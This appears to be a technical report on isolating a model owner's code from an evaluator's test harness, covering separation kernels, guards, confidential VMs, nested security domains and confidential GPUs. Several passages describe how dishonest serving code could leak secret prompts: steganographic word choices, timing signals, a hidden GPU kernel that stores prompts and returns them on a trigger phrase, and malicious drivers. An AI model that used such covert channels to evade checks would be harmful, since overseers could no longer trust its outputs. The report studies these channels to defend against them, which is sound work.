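Governments certify security products under the Common Criteria, an international standard with assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7, the most rigorous. A *protection profile* sets out what a type of product must do. On 29 June 2007, the Information Assurance Directorate of the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*.

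INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system from Green Hills Software for aircraft and other embedded uses, was the first product to meet the profile. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) records that a commercial laboratory completed its evaluation in April 2008 and that the NSA's own team finished trying to break in that August. The tests exercised every instruction and every branch of the code. The product met the profile's standard of "High Robustness" but did not technically satisfy any EAL, because the profile had its own list of requirements. Later documents are less precise. For example, the Partnership's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a newer version gives the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness".

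The 2008 result applied to one version of the software on one circuit board with one model of PowerPC processor, and it excluded device drivers that run with the kernel's privileges. It also assumed that, if any covert channels existed, the customer's trust in the programs on the system not to use them outweighed the risk. A defence ministry that chooses all the software on its own aircraft may reasonably assume this, but an evaluator and a model owner need isolation because they cannot assume it about each other's code. The kernel could reduce most covert channels to any rate the customer wanted, with some loss of speed, but according to the report, customers who needed exact figures would have to arrange further analysis with the developer.

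The profile lasted four years. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes its withdrawal to difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity platforms. Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that the agency still considered separation kernels a sound design choice, but wanted to assess whole systems in their setting rather than certify kernels alone. In the same article, a spokesman for SYSGO, a rival vendor, complained that nobody had maintained the old certificates, so any flaws found since 2011 remained in the certified versions. Green Hills called this "technically correct" but irrelevant, because it kept updating the product for its customers and nobody had published a vulnerability in it. Neither position is reassuring for an AI evaluation, because a GPU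 server is a complex commodity platform whose firmware and drivers change often, so any certificate would soon cover only an outdated version.

Certification remained possible in Europe. In *Multiple Independent Levels of Security*, Furgel and Saftig (2016) wrote a protection profile for MILS operating systems with a minimum assurance level of EAL5 plus additional components.

Mathematical proof is stronger evidence than testing. In 2013 a team from the Australian research institute NICTA published a computer-checked proof that seL4, a small general-purpose kernel, enforces a form of intransitive noninterference. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, not only a design document. It applies when the system's architect has fixed the partitions and their schedule in advance. It assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct,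 and it does not cover timing channels. The team worked with an Arm processor, while the confidential VMs in the pilots used Intel and AMD chips, so an evaluator could not simply reuse the result. Still, the kernel is about the right size for something that both parties have to trust.

Since 2018 the NSA has run a programme named Raise the Bar for guards and diodes, which the US government calls cross-domain products. Its central rule is that filters should be redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and impossible to bypass. For example, two teams might write separate filters for the same kind of message, so that a mistake by one team does not let a forbidden message through. The NSA does not publish the detailed requirements, but the rule would suit an evaluation, where the model owner and the evaluator could each write one filter and read the other's.

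### When neither side ranks above the other

Military security levels are ordered, and information may flow from Low to High without harm. A designer can therefore leave the upward flow almost unrestricted and concentrate on controlling the downward flow. The diode and the Pump both depend on this because they are built to carry data upwards.

An evaluation has no such free direction. Each piece of data can be labeled with the parties whose secrets it may contain: $\{M\}$ for the model owner, $\{E\}$ for the evaluator, or $\{M, E\}$ for both. The weights start as $\{M\}$ and the prompts as $\{E\}$. The model's answer to a prompt is $\{M, E\}$ because it depends on both the weights and the prompt. Neither party has clearance for that label, so in military terms every useful output goes *down*, the direction that needed a human officer in the ACCAT Guard.

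A human officer would help little here. The officer would see the secret prompts, so both parties would need to trust that person. A large test can also involve many thousands of answers, too many to review carefully by hand. The officer might also approve a message with something hidden in it. For example, dishonest serving code could encode a secret test question in its answers to other questions by choosing between "big" and "large" or "begin" and "start". If the evaluator later shared a few of those answers with the owner as harmless samples, the owner could decode the hidden text. An answer with twenty such choices carries 20 bits and still reads normally.

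Rushby's censor could work because message headers have a rigid form, with few fields and few permitted values. Prompts and answers are free text, so a guard can check their length and character set, but a prompt designed to make a model reveal its confidential instructions looks much like any other prompt. The guard's task is easier when the test also has a rigid form. If the only permitted answers are the letters A to D, each answer can carry at most two bits, whatever the serving code does. The guard can enforce this limit without interpreting the question.

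The Pump does not fit unmodified either, because it returns only acknowledgements and an evaluation has to return answers, but its method of separating one side's timing from the other's is still useful. An evaluator whose harness times each answer could learn something about the model's size or the owner's serving methods, even if the serving code is not malicious. A guard that buffers answers and releases them at a steady or randomised pace would hide much of this, but would slow the tests. It would have to do the same for any signal that travels back to the owner, such as a progress report, because serving code that has read the prompts could leak them through the signal's timing, like the malicious program on the High side.

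## Where the boundary between the compartments can run

A guard can inspect only the messages that pass through it, so a layer beneath the two compartments has to block every other route between them. Rushby's separation kernel did this for programs on a single processor. On current servers, the boundary can run between two machines, between two confidential VMs on one machine, between privilege levels inside one VM, or between programs that share an operating system. The choice determines how much code both parties have to trust and whether one party's code controls the other's.

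### Keeping others out and keeping code in

An enclave keeps others out, but it does not restrict the code inside, which can normally send data anywhere. A *sandbox* instead limits what the code inside can reach. A web browser, for example, runs each page's code in a sandbox so that the page cannot read the files on the computer. The browser can see everything the page does, so the sandbox does not protect the page's secrets from the browser.

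Each party in an evaluation needs an enclave around its own code and a sandbox around the other party's. An enclave around the harness hides a test question until the harness sends it to the model. After that, only a sandbox around the serving code can stop the question from going any further. An enclave around the serving code hides the weights from the harness, but only a sandbox around the harness can limit what leaves with the results.

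An ordinary sandbox would not be enough, because whoever runs it can usually look inside. An evaluator who supplied the sandbox for the serving code could read the weights, while an owner who supplied it could leave a security hole in it.

*Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls the two properties confidentiality and encapsulation, and argues that both are a matter of controlling access. Confidentiality means that nobody else may access the code's memory, and encapsulation means that the code may access only what is on a stated list. A single mechanism can therefore enforce both, as long as neither party controls it.

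### Two confidential VMs

The simplest arrangement gives each party a confidential VM on its own machine, so neither party's code has any power over the other's. The VMs check each other's attestations and then exchange prompts and answers over an encrypted connection.

Each VM also gets its own measurement from the hardware. On Intel's TDX, as *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, explains, one register records the VM's initial configuration and firmware before it starts. Four more registers can record what loads afterwards. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) gives the rule for updating them:

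$$R_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA-384}(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{data}),$$

where $R$ is the register's value and $\|$ joins two strings. Software can add to a register but cannot erase anything from it. If the serving VM loads an undeclared program and records it, loading the right program afterwards does not restore the expected value.

Encrypting the traffic adds little delay when the traffic is text. Ghosn and colleagues found that encryption and integrity checks delayed messages between enclaves by 20 microseconds for a kilobyte, 2 milliseconds for a megabyte and 0.24 seconds for 100 megabytes. A prompt and its answer usually total a few kilobytes, and the model may take seconds to generate the answer. A test that copies out the model's activations would add more delay, about 2.4 seconds per gigabyte at the same rate. Even with encryption, the hosts can see when messages pass and how long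 they are, though not what they contain.

Separate machines provide two enclaves but do not sandbox the code inside them. Ghosn and colleagues point out that once one enclave passes data to another, preventing a leak means trusting or verifying everything the second enclave runs. The serving VM has a network connection, and dishonest serving code could use it to send the prompts elsewhere. Each VM therefore needs a second, internal boundary. A small program that both parties have read could hold the encryption keys and control the network, so that the serving code could send data out only through that program.

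Putting both VMs on one machine saves hardware and keeps the separate measurements, but the two VMs then share a chip, its firmware and often its caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) report in *The Road to Trust* that an empty call between an application and its enclave takes about 1.5 milliseconds in vSGX, an earlier system that puts them in two VMs, and 12 microseconds in their own system, which keeps both in one VM. The slower calls would matter to a database that makes thousands of them a second, but they add little delay to a harness that makes one call per prompt.

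Sharing firmware is more worrying. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) examines version 1.5 of the TDX module, the Intel software that protects confidential VMs from the host. Support for moving running VMs between machines and for dividing a VM into partitions had added 34,862 lines of code. Google carried out the review with Intel's help and found one flaw that let the host take over a confidential VM completely and four that could leak the module's own secret memory. Intel has fixed all five, and attestation reports include a security version number, so a party can refuse machines running the old code.

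On a single machine, a flaw like the first could expose both parties' secrets. If the evaluator used an AMD machine and the owner an Intel one, a flaw in TDX would expose the weights and any prompts that had already reached the model, but not the answer keys or the scoring code. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of the confidentiality and integrity of AMD's SEV platform. However, the proofs apply to a formal model of the platform, so a firmware mistake that the formal model leaves out could still give the host access.

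### Privilege levels inside one confidential VM

The alternative is to run both parties' code in one VM and divide the VM internally. The operating system's kernel is hard to trust to keep the two apart. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) notes that Linux has more than 31 million lines of code and that people discover hundreds of vulnerabilities in it each year. *Veil* instead uses a much smaller monitor that has more privilege than the kernel.

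AMD's SEV-SNP chips can separate compartments within a VM using *virtual machine privilege levels* (VMPLs). The four levels run from 0, the most powerful, to 3. Each virtual processor gets a permanent level when the VM creates it. According to *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026), a hardware table lists what each level may do with each page of memory, and software at one level can change the permissions of less powerful levels. The processor blocks a kernel at level 3 from reading a page reserved for level 0, even if an attacker fully controls that kernel.

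Veil uses the levels as follows:

| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor |
| 1 | Trusted services, including the one that manages enclaves |
| 2 | Enclaves, without kernel privileges |
| 3 | The operating system and ordinary programs |

In Veil's layout, the owner's code and the evaluator's would both run as enclaves at level 2. Putting the owner's code at level 1 would be a mistake, because privileged code there could change the evaluator's memory permissions. Since both enclaves run at the same level, the enclave service has to separate them with page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory. Before an enclave starts, the service checks that it shares no physical page with another enclave. It then hashes the enclave's contents and permissions, which gives each enclave its own measurement.

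The monitor and services come to about 4,100 lines of code, few enough that two parties who distrust each other could realistically read them. The prototype leaves out the cryptographic code for measuring enclaves and communicating with remote users, so a complete version would be somewhat longer. Programs that used a protected service ran 2% to 64% slower. Ahmad and colleagues also had to add about 400 lines to the host's hypervisor, so a cloud company would have to cooperate.

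NestedSGX, by Wang and colleagues, needs no changes to the hypervisor. It runs the monitor and the enclaves together at level 0 and the operating system at level 1. The enclaves have no kernel privileges, and page tables stop them from accessing the monitor. Sharing a level makes calls between the two faster, because every change of level goes through the hypervisor. But it puts unread code at level 0, the most powerful level. For anyone concerned about this, Wang and colleagues suggest putting the enclaves at level 1 and the operating system at level 3. Their main version slowed programs that mostly compute or use memory by less than 2% on average, and programs with heavy input and output by less than 16%.

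NestedSGX produces separate measurements with a chain of two signatures:

1. The monitor generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key into an attestation report.
2. The chip signs that report, which also contains the monitor's measurement.
3. The monitor measures each enclave as it loads.
4. The monitor's private key signs a second report, with the enclave's measurement.

An evaluator can follow the chain from AMD's certificate to a monitor whose code it has read, and from there to its own harness and the owner's serving code, which it has not read. The monitor does the measuring, so it has to run at a higher privilege level than the operating system. Otherwise, the operating system could request reports in the monitor's name and present a false measurement as genuine.

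Measuring a program when it starts doesn't cover code it loads later. Mao and Chang's monitor, which runs at level 0, covers this code by comparing the hash of each program or library file with an approved list before the operating system can make the file executable. Such a check could have blocked the substitute library that Trail of Bits warned about in WhatsApp's system.

Veil and NestedSGX build enclaves to protect sensitive programs from a compromised operating system. An enclave in Veil still depends on that operating system for file and network access, so malicious serving code could copy the prompts into a shared buffer and have the operating system send them out. Cabin (2024) uses the same hardware to confine *untrusted* programs, by running them with less privilege than the operating system. An evaluation would have to combine the two designs. Erebor, a sandbox designed by Zhang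 and colleagues, puts a monitor inside the VM without using VMPLs or changing the hypervisor.

Intel's counterpart to VMPLs is *TD partitioning*. A small hypervisor inside the confidential VM, known as L1, can run up to three further VMs, known as L2s. Ge, Kuo and Cui (2022) had earlier run an ordinary VM under a similar hypervisor inside a confidential VM. For an evaluation, L1 could be the monitor whose code both parties read, with one L2 for the serving code, one for the harness and one for a guard. Each L2 can contain a whole operating system, so moving existing serving code into one should be easier than repackaging it as a self-contained enclave program. But the hardware's report covers the confidential VM as a whole, so L1 would have to measure each L2 itself and sign a second report, as the monitor does in NestedSGX.

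### Nested domains under one monitor

Tyche applies one set of rules to the whole machine. Its monitor runs beneath everything else, including the cloud company's hypervisor, and puts all other software into *security domains*. Each domain has a list of the memory, processor cores and devices it may use. A domain can create further domains inside itself, but it can give them only resources it already has.

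Ghosn and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who wants to send private prompts to a proprietary model on a cloud server. The user does not trust the cloud company or the model owner with the prompts. The owner does not trust the user or the cloud company with the weights, and the cloud company does not trust either of them with its machine. Of the three domains, SD0 contains the cloud company's hypervisor, SD1 is the user's confidential VM, and SD2, inside SD1, contains the owner's model and the program that runs it.

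The domains divide up memory with two operations. To *alias* a region is to create a second right of access to it while keeping the first, so that two domains can share it. To *carve* a region is to split it off and give up access to it. If the machine's memory runs from address $a_0$ to $a_5$, the set-up takes five steps:

1. At start-up, the monitor gives SD0 all the memory from $a_0$ to $a_5$.
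2. SD0 aliases $a_1$–$a_2$ and sends the alias to SD1.
3. SD0 carves off $a_2$–$a_5$ and sends it to SD1.
4. SD1 aliases $a_3$–$a_4$ and sends the alias to SD2.
5. SD1 carves off $a_4$–$a_5$ and sends it to SD2.

| Region | Who can access it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$–$a_1$ | SD0 | The hypervisor |
| $a_1$–$a_2$ | SD0 and SD1 | Encrypted network traffic |
| $a_2$–$a_3$ | SD1 | The user's software and decrypted prompts |
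| $a_3$–$a_4$ | SD1 and SD2 | Readable prompts and replies |
| $a_4$–$a_5$ | SD2 | The decrypted weights and the program that runs them |

A prompt arrives encrypted in $a_1$–$a_2$. SD1 decrypts it in its own memory and copies it to $a_3$–$a_4$, where SD2 reads it and writes a reply. SD1 then encrypts the reply and sends it out through $a_1$–$a_2$. The weights arrive by the same route, but they are encrypted under a key that SD1 does not have, and SD2 decrypts them in $a_4$–$a_5$.

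The monitor treats a region as exclusive only if an unbroken chain of carves leads to it from the original block. The weights' region is exclusive because SD0 carved it off for SD1 and SD1 carved it off for SD2. The cloud company can still reclaim its memory by revoking what it gave SD1, which also cancels everything SD1 passed on. To prevent revocation from being used to steal the weights, SD0 can mark a region "clean" when it sends it, and the monitor will then fill that region with zeros before returning it. SD1 can do the same for regions it sends to SD2.

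All three parties check an attestation with two parts. The first comes from a TPM, a security chip, and covers the start-up process and the monitor. The second comes from the monitor and lists each domain's memory regions, cores, permitted calls to the monitor and rules for interrupts (the signals that make a processor stop and attend to something else). Each party looks for different things:

- The cloud company checks that it can reclaim its resources and still handles interrupts.
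- The user checks that SD0 cannot access SD1's private memory. The user also checks that SD2's regions all come from SD1's exclusive memory and that SD2 cannot acquire new ones. SD2 then has no route to the network except through SD1.
- The owner checks that SD2 has exclusive memory for the weights before sending the key.
- The user and the owner both check that interrupts will not reveal the contents of their processor registers and that the monitor will erase memory before returning it.

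SD2 is an enclave from the owner's point of view and a sandbox from the user's. The user doesn't need to read the owner's code, because the list of regions shows where that code can send data.

Ghosn and colleagues had a compressed version of Llama 3.2, with about one billion parameters, generate 1,000 tokens on four threads of an Intel i7-10700, a desktop processor. The model ran about 2% slower than on ordinary Linux. The test used no GPU and no memory encryption. The result is good evidence that the nesting itself adds little overhead when a model spends nearly all its time computing, but much weaker evidence about a frontier model spread over several GPUs. Programs that send many small network messages slowed down far more, mainly because of the extra copying.

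Tyche is a research prototype with a monitor of about 10,000 lines of code. Its threat model excludes physical attacks, so someone who could read the memory chips would find the weights unencrypted. The monitor clears some processor state when it switches between domains but does not otherwise address side channels, such as one domain using a shared cache to infer what another is doing. A cloud company would also have to install the monitor beneath its own hypervisor. Ghosn and colleagues consider running Tyche as a TDX module but doubt that Intel would allow it. Running it as an L1 hypervisor would be more realistic but limit it to three L2 virtual machines.

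The example would also need changing for an evaluation, because SD1 belongs to the user, who can do anything with the replies, and a model owner may want limits on what the harness sends out. SD1 could instead be a neutral domain that contains only the guards, with the serving code and the harness running as separate domains inside it. Each would share one region with the guards and none with the other. Ghosn and colleagues did not test this layout, but it would need only the operations they describe.

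### Language sandboxes and containers

A language-level sandbox puts the boundary in software. For instance, a program called a runtime keeps the WebAssembly compartments of Thijsman and colleagues apart, so both parties have to trust the runtime, the agent that configures it and the operating system underneath. The slowdown ranged from negligible to about a factor of two, depending on how a program uses memory. Thijsman and colleagues recommend considering hardware virtualisation where security requirements are higher. A language-level sandbox may suit the harness, which mostly handles text, but a large serving stack with its own GPU kernels would be hard to convert.

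Containers are the most convenient option, because much commercial software already runs in them. A container is a group of programs with its own view of files and the network, but all the containers in a VM share one kernel. If the serving code exploits a bug in that kernel, it can read the harness's memory.

Separate measurements do not solve this problem. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* describes attestation for individual pods (groups of containers that run together) inside one TDX VM. The system also has an irreversible switch that denies pods access to the VM's own network and file paths. An evaluator could confirm which pod is the owner's, but only the shared kernel would separate that pod from the harness. Containers make more sense within a compartment, where an owner can use them to organise its own code.

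### Choosing between the placements

| Placement | What enforces the boundary | Who controls whom | What both parties must trust | Separate measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines | Each machine's chip | Neither party controls the other | Both chips and their firmware; a small confining program in each VM | Yes, from the hardware |
| Two VMs on one machine | One chip | Neither party controls the other; one host schedules both | One chip and its firmware; a small confining program in each VM | Yes, from the hardware |
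| AMD privilege levels | The chip's permission table, plus page tables | The monitor controls both | The chip, the monitor and its services | Yes, from the monitor |
| Intel partitions | The TDX module and the L1 hypervisor | L1 controls up to three L2s | The chip, the TDX module and L1 | Only if L1 makes them |
| Nested domains (Tyche) | The monitor, using virtualisation hardware | A domain can stop the domains inside it but not read their exclusive memory | The processor, the TPM, the start-up code and the monitor | Yes, from the monitor |
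| Language sandbox | The runtime | The runtime controls both | The chip, the guest kernel, the runtime and its agent | Only if trusted software makes them |
| Containers | The guest kernel | The kernel controls both | The chip, the whole guest kernel and the container software | Only if trusted software makes them |

For a test that exchanges only prompts and answers, two machines are probably better. The delay is negligible, and the harness may need no GPU, so the extra cost could be a single ordinary server. The answer keys and scoring code never share a processor with the owner's code, which matters because Veil, NestedSGX and Tyche all leave side channels largely unsolved. The evaluator can also choose its own chip maker and host, which would have been useful in the Gemini pilots, where Google owned the model and operated the cloud.

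If the serving code and the harness run on separate machines, the serving code still needs a sandbox. The sandbox can be simpler, because it has to control what leaves the serving code but doesn't have to protect a harness in the same VM.

Running both compartments on one machine is preferable when the evaluator needs large amounts of data from inside the model, such as activations for every token, or when a network operator could learn too much just from the timing and size of the messages. In those cases, a monitor with a few thousand lines of code seems a much safer boundary than a shared Linux kernel.

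## GPUs and the owner's own kernels

The hardware that divides a confidential VM into compartments works on the main processor and its memory. A GPU has its own memory, firmware and page tables, so two programs that a monitor keeps apart on the processor may not be isolated from each other on the GPU.

Most serving code needs a GPU. Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, ran DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in a confidential VM without a GPU and on an ordinary machine with a GPU. The 14-billion-parameter version generated 3.4 tokens per second in the VM and 69 on the machine with the GPU.

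### How a GPU joins a confidential VM

By default, no device can access a confidential VM's memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, and their successors, Blackwell GPUs such as the B200, get access.

1. The host turns on the GPU's confidential mode and assigns the whole GPU to the VM.
2. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the VM, opens a secure session with the GPU's firmware. The two derive a shared key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, so the key itself never crosses the link.
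3. Software in the VM requests a signed attestation report from the GPU and checks it.
4. The GPU begins to accept programs.
5. When the work ends, the system clears the GPU's state before the VM shuts down.

Prompts and weights reach the GPU through a *bounce buffer*, a staging area in memory that the host can read. The driver encrypts them and writes them to the buffer, and the GPU copies them into its own memory and decrypts them. Answers return the same way. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration. The encryption depends on a counter, so the same prompt is encrypted differently each time, and a message that the host records and resends fails to decrypt.

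The GPU computes on unencrypted data, but in confidential mode it blocks the host from accessing that data. It disables the debugging port and the performance counters, and the server's remote management chip can read little more than the card's health status.

A newer method encrypts the link in hardware and lets the GPU read the VM's memory without a staging area. It needs a Blackwell GPU, a compatible processor, and suitable firmware and drivers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA did not yet support it.

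### Tying the GPU's report to the processor's

The GPU creates a signing key when it starts, and a permanent key inside the chip signs that key. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, checks that nobody has revoked them, and compares the GPU's measurements with a list that NVIDIA publishes.

A GPU's attestation report proves that a genuine GPU is running known firmware somewhere, but not that the GPU belongs to the VM that will receive the prompts. A dishonest operator could try to pair a genuine report from one VM with a genuine report from a GPU in another machine.

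The security company CENSUS connected the two reports by hand when it tested Intel TDX with an H100 on Google Cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) gives the procedure:

1. The client sends a fresh random number to a server program in the VM.
2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate. It puts the random number and a hash of the certificate into the processor's attestation report.
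3. The client checks the report and opens an encrypted connection using that certificate, so it knows that the connection ends inside the measured VM.
4. The server challenges the GPU with another random number. It also checks that confidential mode is on and development mode is off.
5. The server returns a token from NVIDIA's attestation service. The client checks the token and uploads its work over the same connection.

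The client relies on the server program to connect the reports, because the client has no other evidence that the token describes the attached GPU. In an evaluation, this program therefore has to be a small component that the evaluator has read, separate from the owner's hidden serving code.

*OpenPcc* (2026), a research system for private AI services, produces a single token that covers both reports and the VM's public key. The client can check everything at once and then encrypt its prompt to that key. This is more convenient, but measured software in the VM still has to collect the GPU's report correctly.

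CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration but does not establish the integrity of the driver, which handles the session keys. A malicious driver could interfere with the secure session while the GPU's measurements remained correct. The processor's attestation therefore has to cover the driver, for instance by measuring a system image that contains it.

A GPU can be marked "ready" without anyone having checked it. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, a user can set the ready state manually, and CENSUS observed that the attestation report does not include this state.

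The rest of CENSUS's assessment was mixed. Attestation generally worked as intended, and CENSUS reproduced several of the VM's measurements. But Google did not publish the source code of the VM's starting firmware, so reproducing the firmware's hash did not reveal what the firmware does. Intel could also, in principle, re-sign a falsified report without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. The VM crashed with an NVIDIA driver newer than the recommended one. CENSUS tested an early-access service that Google has since released generally, so some of the practical problems may be gone, but the design itself depends on the manufacturers.

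EnclaveX, built by Schambach and colleagues, extends the chain to individual programs. A measured module in the VM's kernel hashes each application, and a separate service releases decryption keys only to approved ones. Checking the processor and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and checking the application added 0.015 seconds. These times are somewhat low because the verifier ran on the same machine and the team skipped some checks. It left out one because its Intel hardware was pre-production, and it also ignored any GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise. Still, a few seconds at start-up would hardly matter to an evaluation.

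EnclaveX is designed to stop a cloud administrator who logs in to the VM from obtaining an application's secrets. It relies on the VM's kernel to protect the application's memory, so serving code and a harness in the same VM would be no better separated than two containers.

### One confidential GPU cannot serve two compartments

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one physical GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and computing units. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, which describes software released in May 2026, states that "MIG and vGPU are not supported in CC mode". CC mode is confidential mode, and vGPU is a way of sharing a GPU among virtual machines. NVIDIA's advertising contradicts this by describing the MIG parts as isolated "with confidential computing".

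The technical documentation is more believable, and CENSUS's experience is consistent with it. When the company tried to turn on MIG in its confidential VM, the command returned "Not Supported". CENSUS did not establish whether the cloud service, the hardware or the driver was responsible. If MIG did work in a confidential VM, CENSUS expects that each part of the GPU would have its own driver and keys, which would suit an evaluation well.

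Two programs in the same VM can still share a GPU, but they then depend on the same driver to keep their data apart. Both parties would have to trust the driver, another large program, in addition to the guest kernel. According to the 2025 release notes, programs in confidential mode also cannot use NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs run on a GPU at once.

The owner's compartment therefore has to take whole GPUs. The harness can run on ordinary processors unless it uses a second AI model to grade the answers, in which case it needs its own GPU.

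The GPU for the evaluator's grading model can be in the same server only in some set-ups. The release notes allow several confidential VMs on one machine, with one GPU each. But NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its container software, requires all the GPUs on a machine to go to one VM, as does the eight-GPU mode on Hopper. If the owner's model is large, the grading model will probably have to run on another machine, which suits the two-machine layout anyway.

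### Links between GPUs and between machines

A large model's weights are spread over several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results for every token. These results reveal information about both the prompts and the model. On NVIDIA's servers, they travel over NVLink, a fast direct connection between GPUs.

Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic in confidential mode. To compensate, it assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to a single VM. This keeps other VMs off the links but does not stop someone with physical access from tapping them. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms the weakness but adds that the necessary equipment may be hard to find because NVLink is proprietary. That would hinder a casual thief more than an intelligence agency trying to steal a frontier model.

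Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs in one VM, though this feature arrived later than the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited a confidential VM to one Blackwell GPU. By May 2026, NVIDIA's list of supported systems included several B200s in one VM, and the *Release Notes* for the next version add the B300.

Eight GPUs are enough for some very large models. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, and the 744 billion weights of GLM-5.1 take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. The remaining memory has to hold the working data for every prompt in progress.

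Splitting a model over several servers is harder. Serving systems normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the processor. The 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode. Without it, data would have to pass through each VM's encrypted staging area and then over an encrypted network connection, which would probably be too slow for a model that exchanges data at every layer. OpenPcc can use many servers, but it sends each request to only one of them, so adding servers lets it handle more users but not a bigger model.

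NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, Rubin, is meant to raise the eight-GPU limit. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors, encrypts every connection between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same speed as without encryption. If the rack performs as advertised, it would remove that limit for most evaluations, but a model spread over several racks would still have the network problem.

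### What hidden kernels can do

Models that use standard software may run in NVIDIA's confidential mode without code changes, as NVIDIA promises, but the release notes list many functions that do not work in that mode. These include functions for giving the GPU direct access to existing CPU memory, importing memory from outside the program, and timing GPU work with the usual event timers. The eight-GPU Hopper mode also lacks the driver functions for multicast, in which one GPU sends the same data to several others at once.

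Custom kernels are more likely to use such functions because developers write them to get the most out of the hardware. One example is FlashInfer, a public library that tries several kernels and selects the fastest. It normally uses event timers to compare them, so its developers had to switch to another clock for confidential mode. An owner who makes many changes like this will be testing slightly different code from what serves its customers.

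A hidden kernel can read the evaluator's prompts. Confidential mode does not prevent this, and NVIDIA warns that the mode does not protect against threats inside the VM.

A malicious kernel could copy the prompts to unused GPU memory during the test without sending any unusual message out of the compartment. A thousand prompts of two kilobytes each take up two megabytes, which nobody would notice among 141 gigabytes. Weeks later, an employee of the owner could send the model a prearranged nonsense phrase, and the kernel could return the stored prompts as the answer.

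A malicious driver could also give the session keys to the host, or write unencrypted prompts into the staging area, where the host can read them. If the owner also operated the machine, or cooperated with whoever did, the owner could then obtain the prompts. Something outside the owner's control therefore has to restrict which memory the serving VM can share with the host.

### Clearing the GPU afterwards

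Serving code that isn't malicious also leaves data behind. While a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them for later tokens. Serving software often keeps the cache after a request, in case another prompt begins with the same words. OpenPcc cites research showing that prompts can be reconstructed from these results, so it erases them before each response leaves the server.

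Erasing the cache after every question would slow a test in which each prompt starts with the same long instructions. If only the evaluator is using that copy of the model, the cache can safely stay until the test is over, provided nobody else uses the same VM before then or afterwards.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the system clears the GPU's state at the end of a VM's life, and the hardware destroys the encryption keys when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. Neither happens automatically between two jobs in the same VM, where the serving code decides what to delete. The parties should therefore start a new VM for each test, then shut it down and reset the GPUs before anyone uses them again. They still have to trust NVIDIA's firmware to clear everything.

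Serving code could get around the GPU reset by saving the prompts to disk and reading them back afterwards. CENSUS describes a VM that would make this possible, because it creates its own disk key and can recover it later without outside permission. The simplest solution is to give the serving VM no writable permanent storage. Alternatively, an outside service can hold the key and refuse to release it once the test is over.

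### What confidential mode costs

Confidential mode slows the traffic between the processor and the GPU, while the GPU itself computes at full speed. A small model with few users spends much of its time on that traffic, so it suffers most. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports much smaller losses for a large model than Schambach and colleagues found for a small one:

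| Source | Model and hardware | Conditions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, one H200 | 128 tokens in and out, batches of 1 to 64 | 62.8% throughput overhead, falling to 35.0% with larger batches |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, 744 billion parameters, eight H200s | Ordinary serving | 6.7% slower |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | The same | With hooks that copy activations | 33.4% slower |
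| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, B300 server | 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% lower throughput |

NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen configurations reached that level. The comparison also left out symmetric memory, an option that speeds up communication between GPUs, so an owner who normally relies on it could lose considerably more speed than the table shows. The 6.7% figure for GLM-5.1 excludes encryption of the links between GPUs, because Hopper does not offer it.

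The activation hooks slow down token generation because they turn off the GPU's replay of recorded commands (NVIDIA calls the recordings CUDA Graphs). Suppose generating a token takes 500 operations, and encryption adds 10 microseconds to each command the processor sends. Encryption then adds 5 milliseconds per token if the processor sends each operation separately, but only 10 microseconds if one command replays all 500.

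McCann-Sayles and Verma's separate test of this effect gives the actual times:

| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 0.049 s |
| Replay off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 0.525 s |
| Replay off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 0.601 s |

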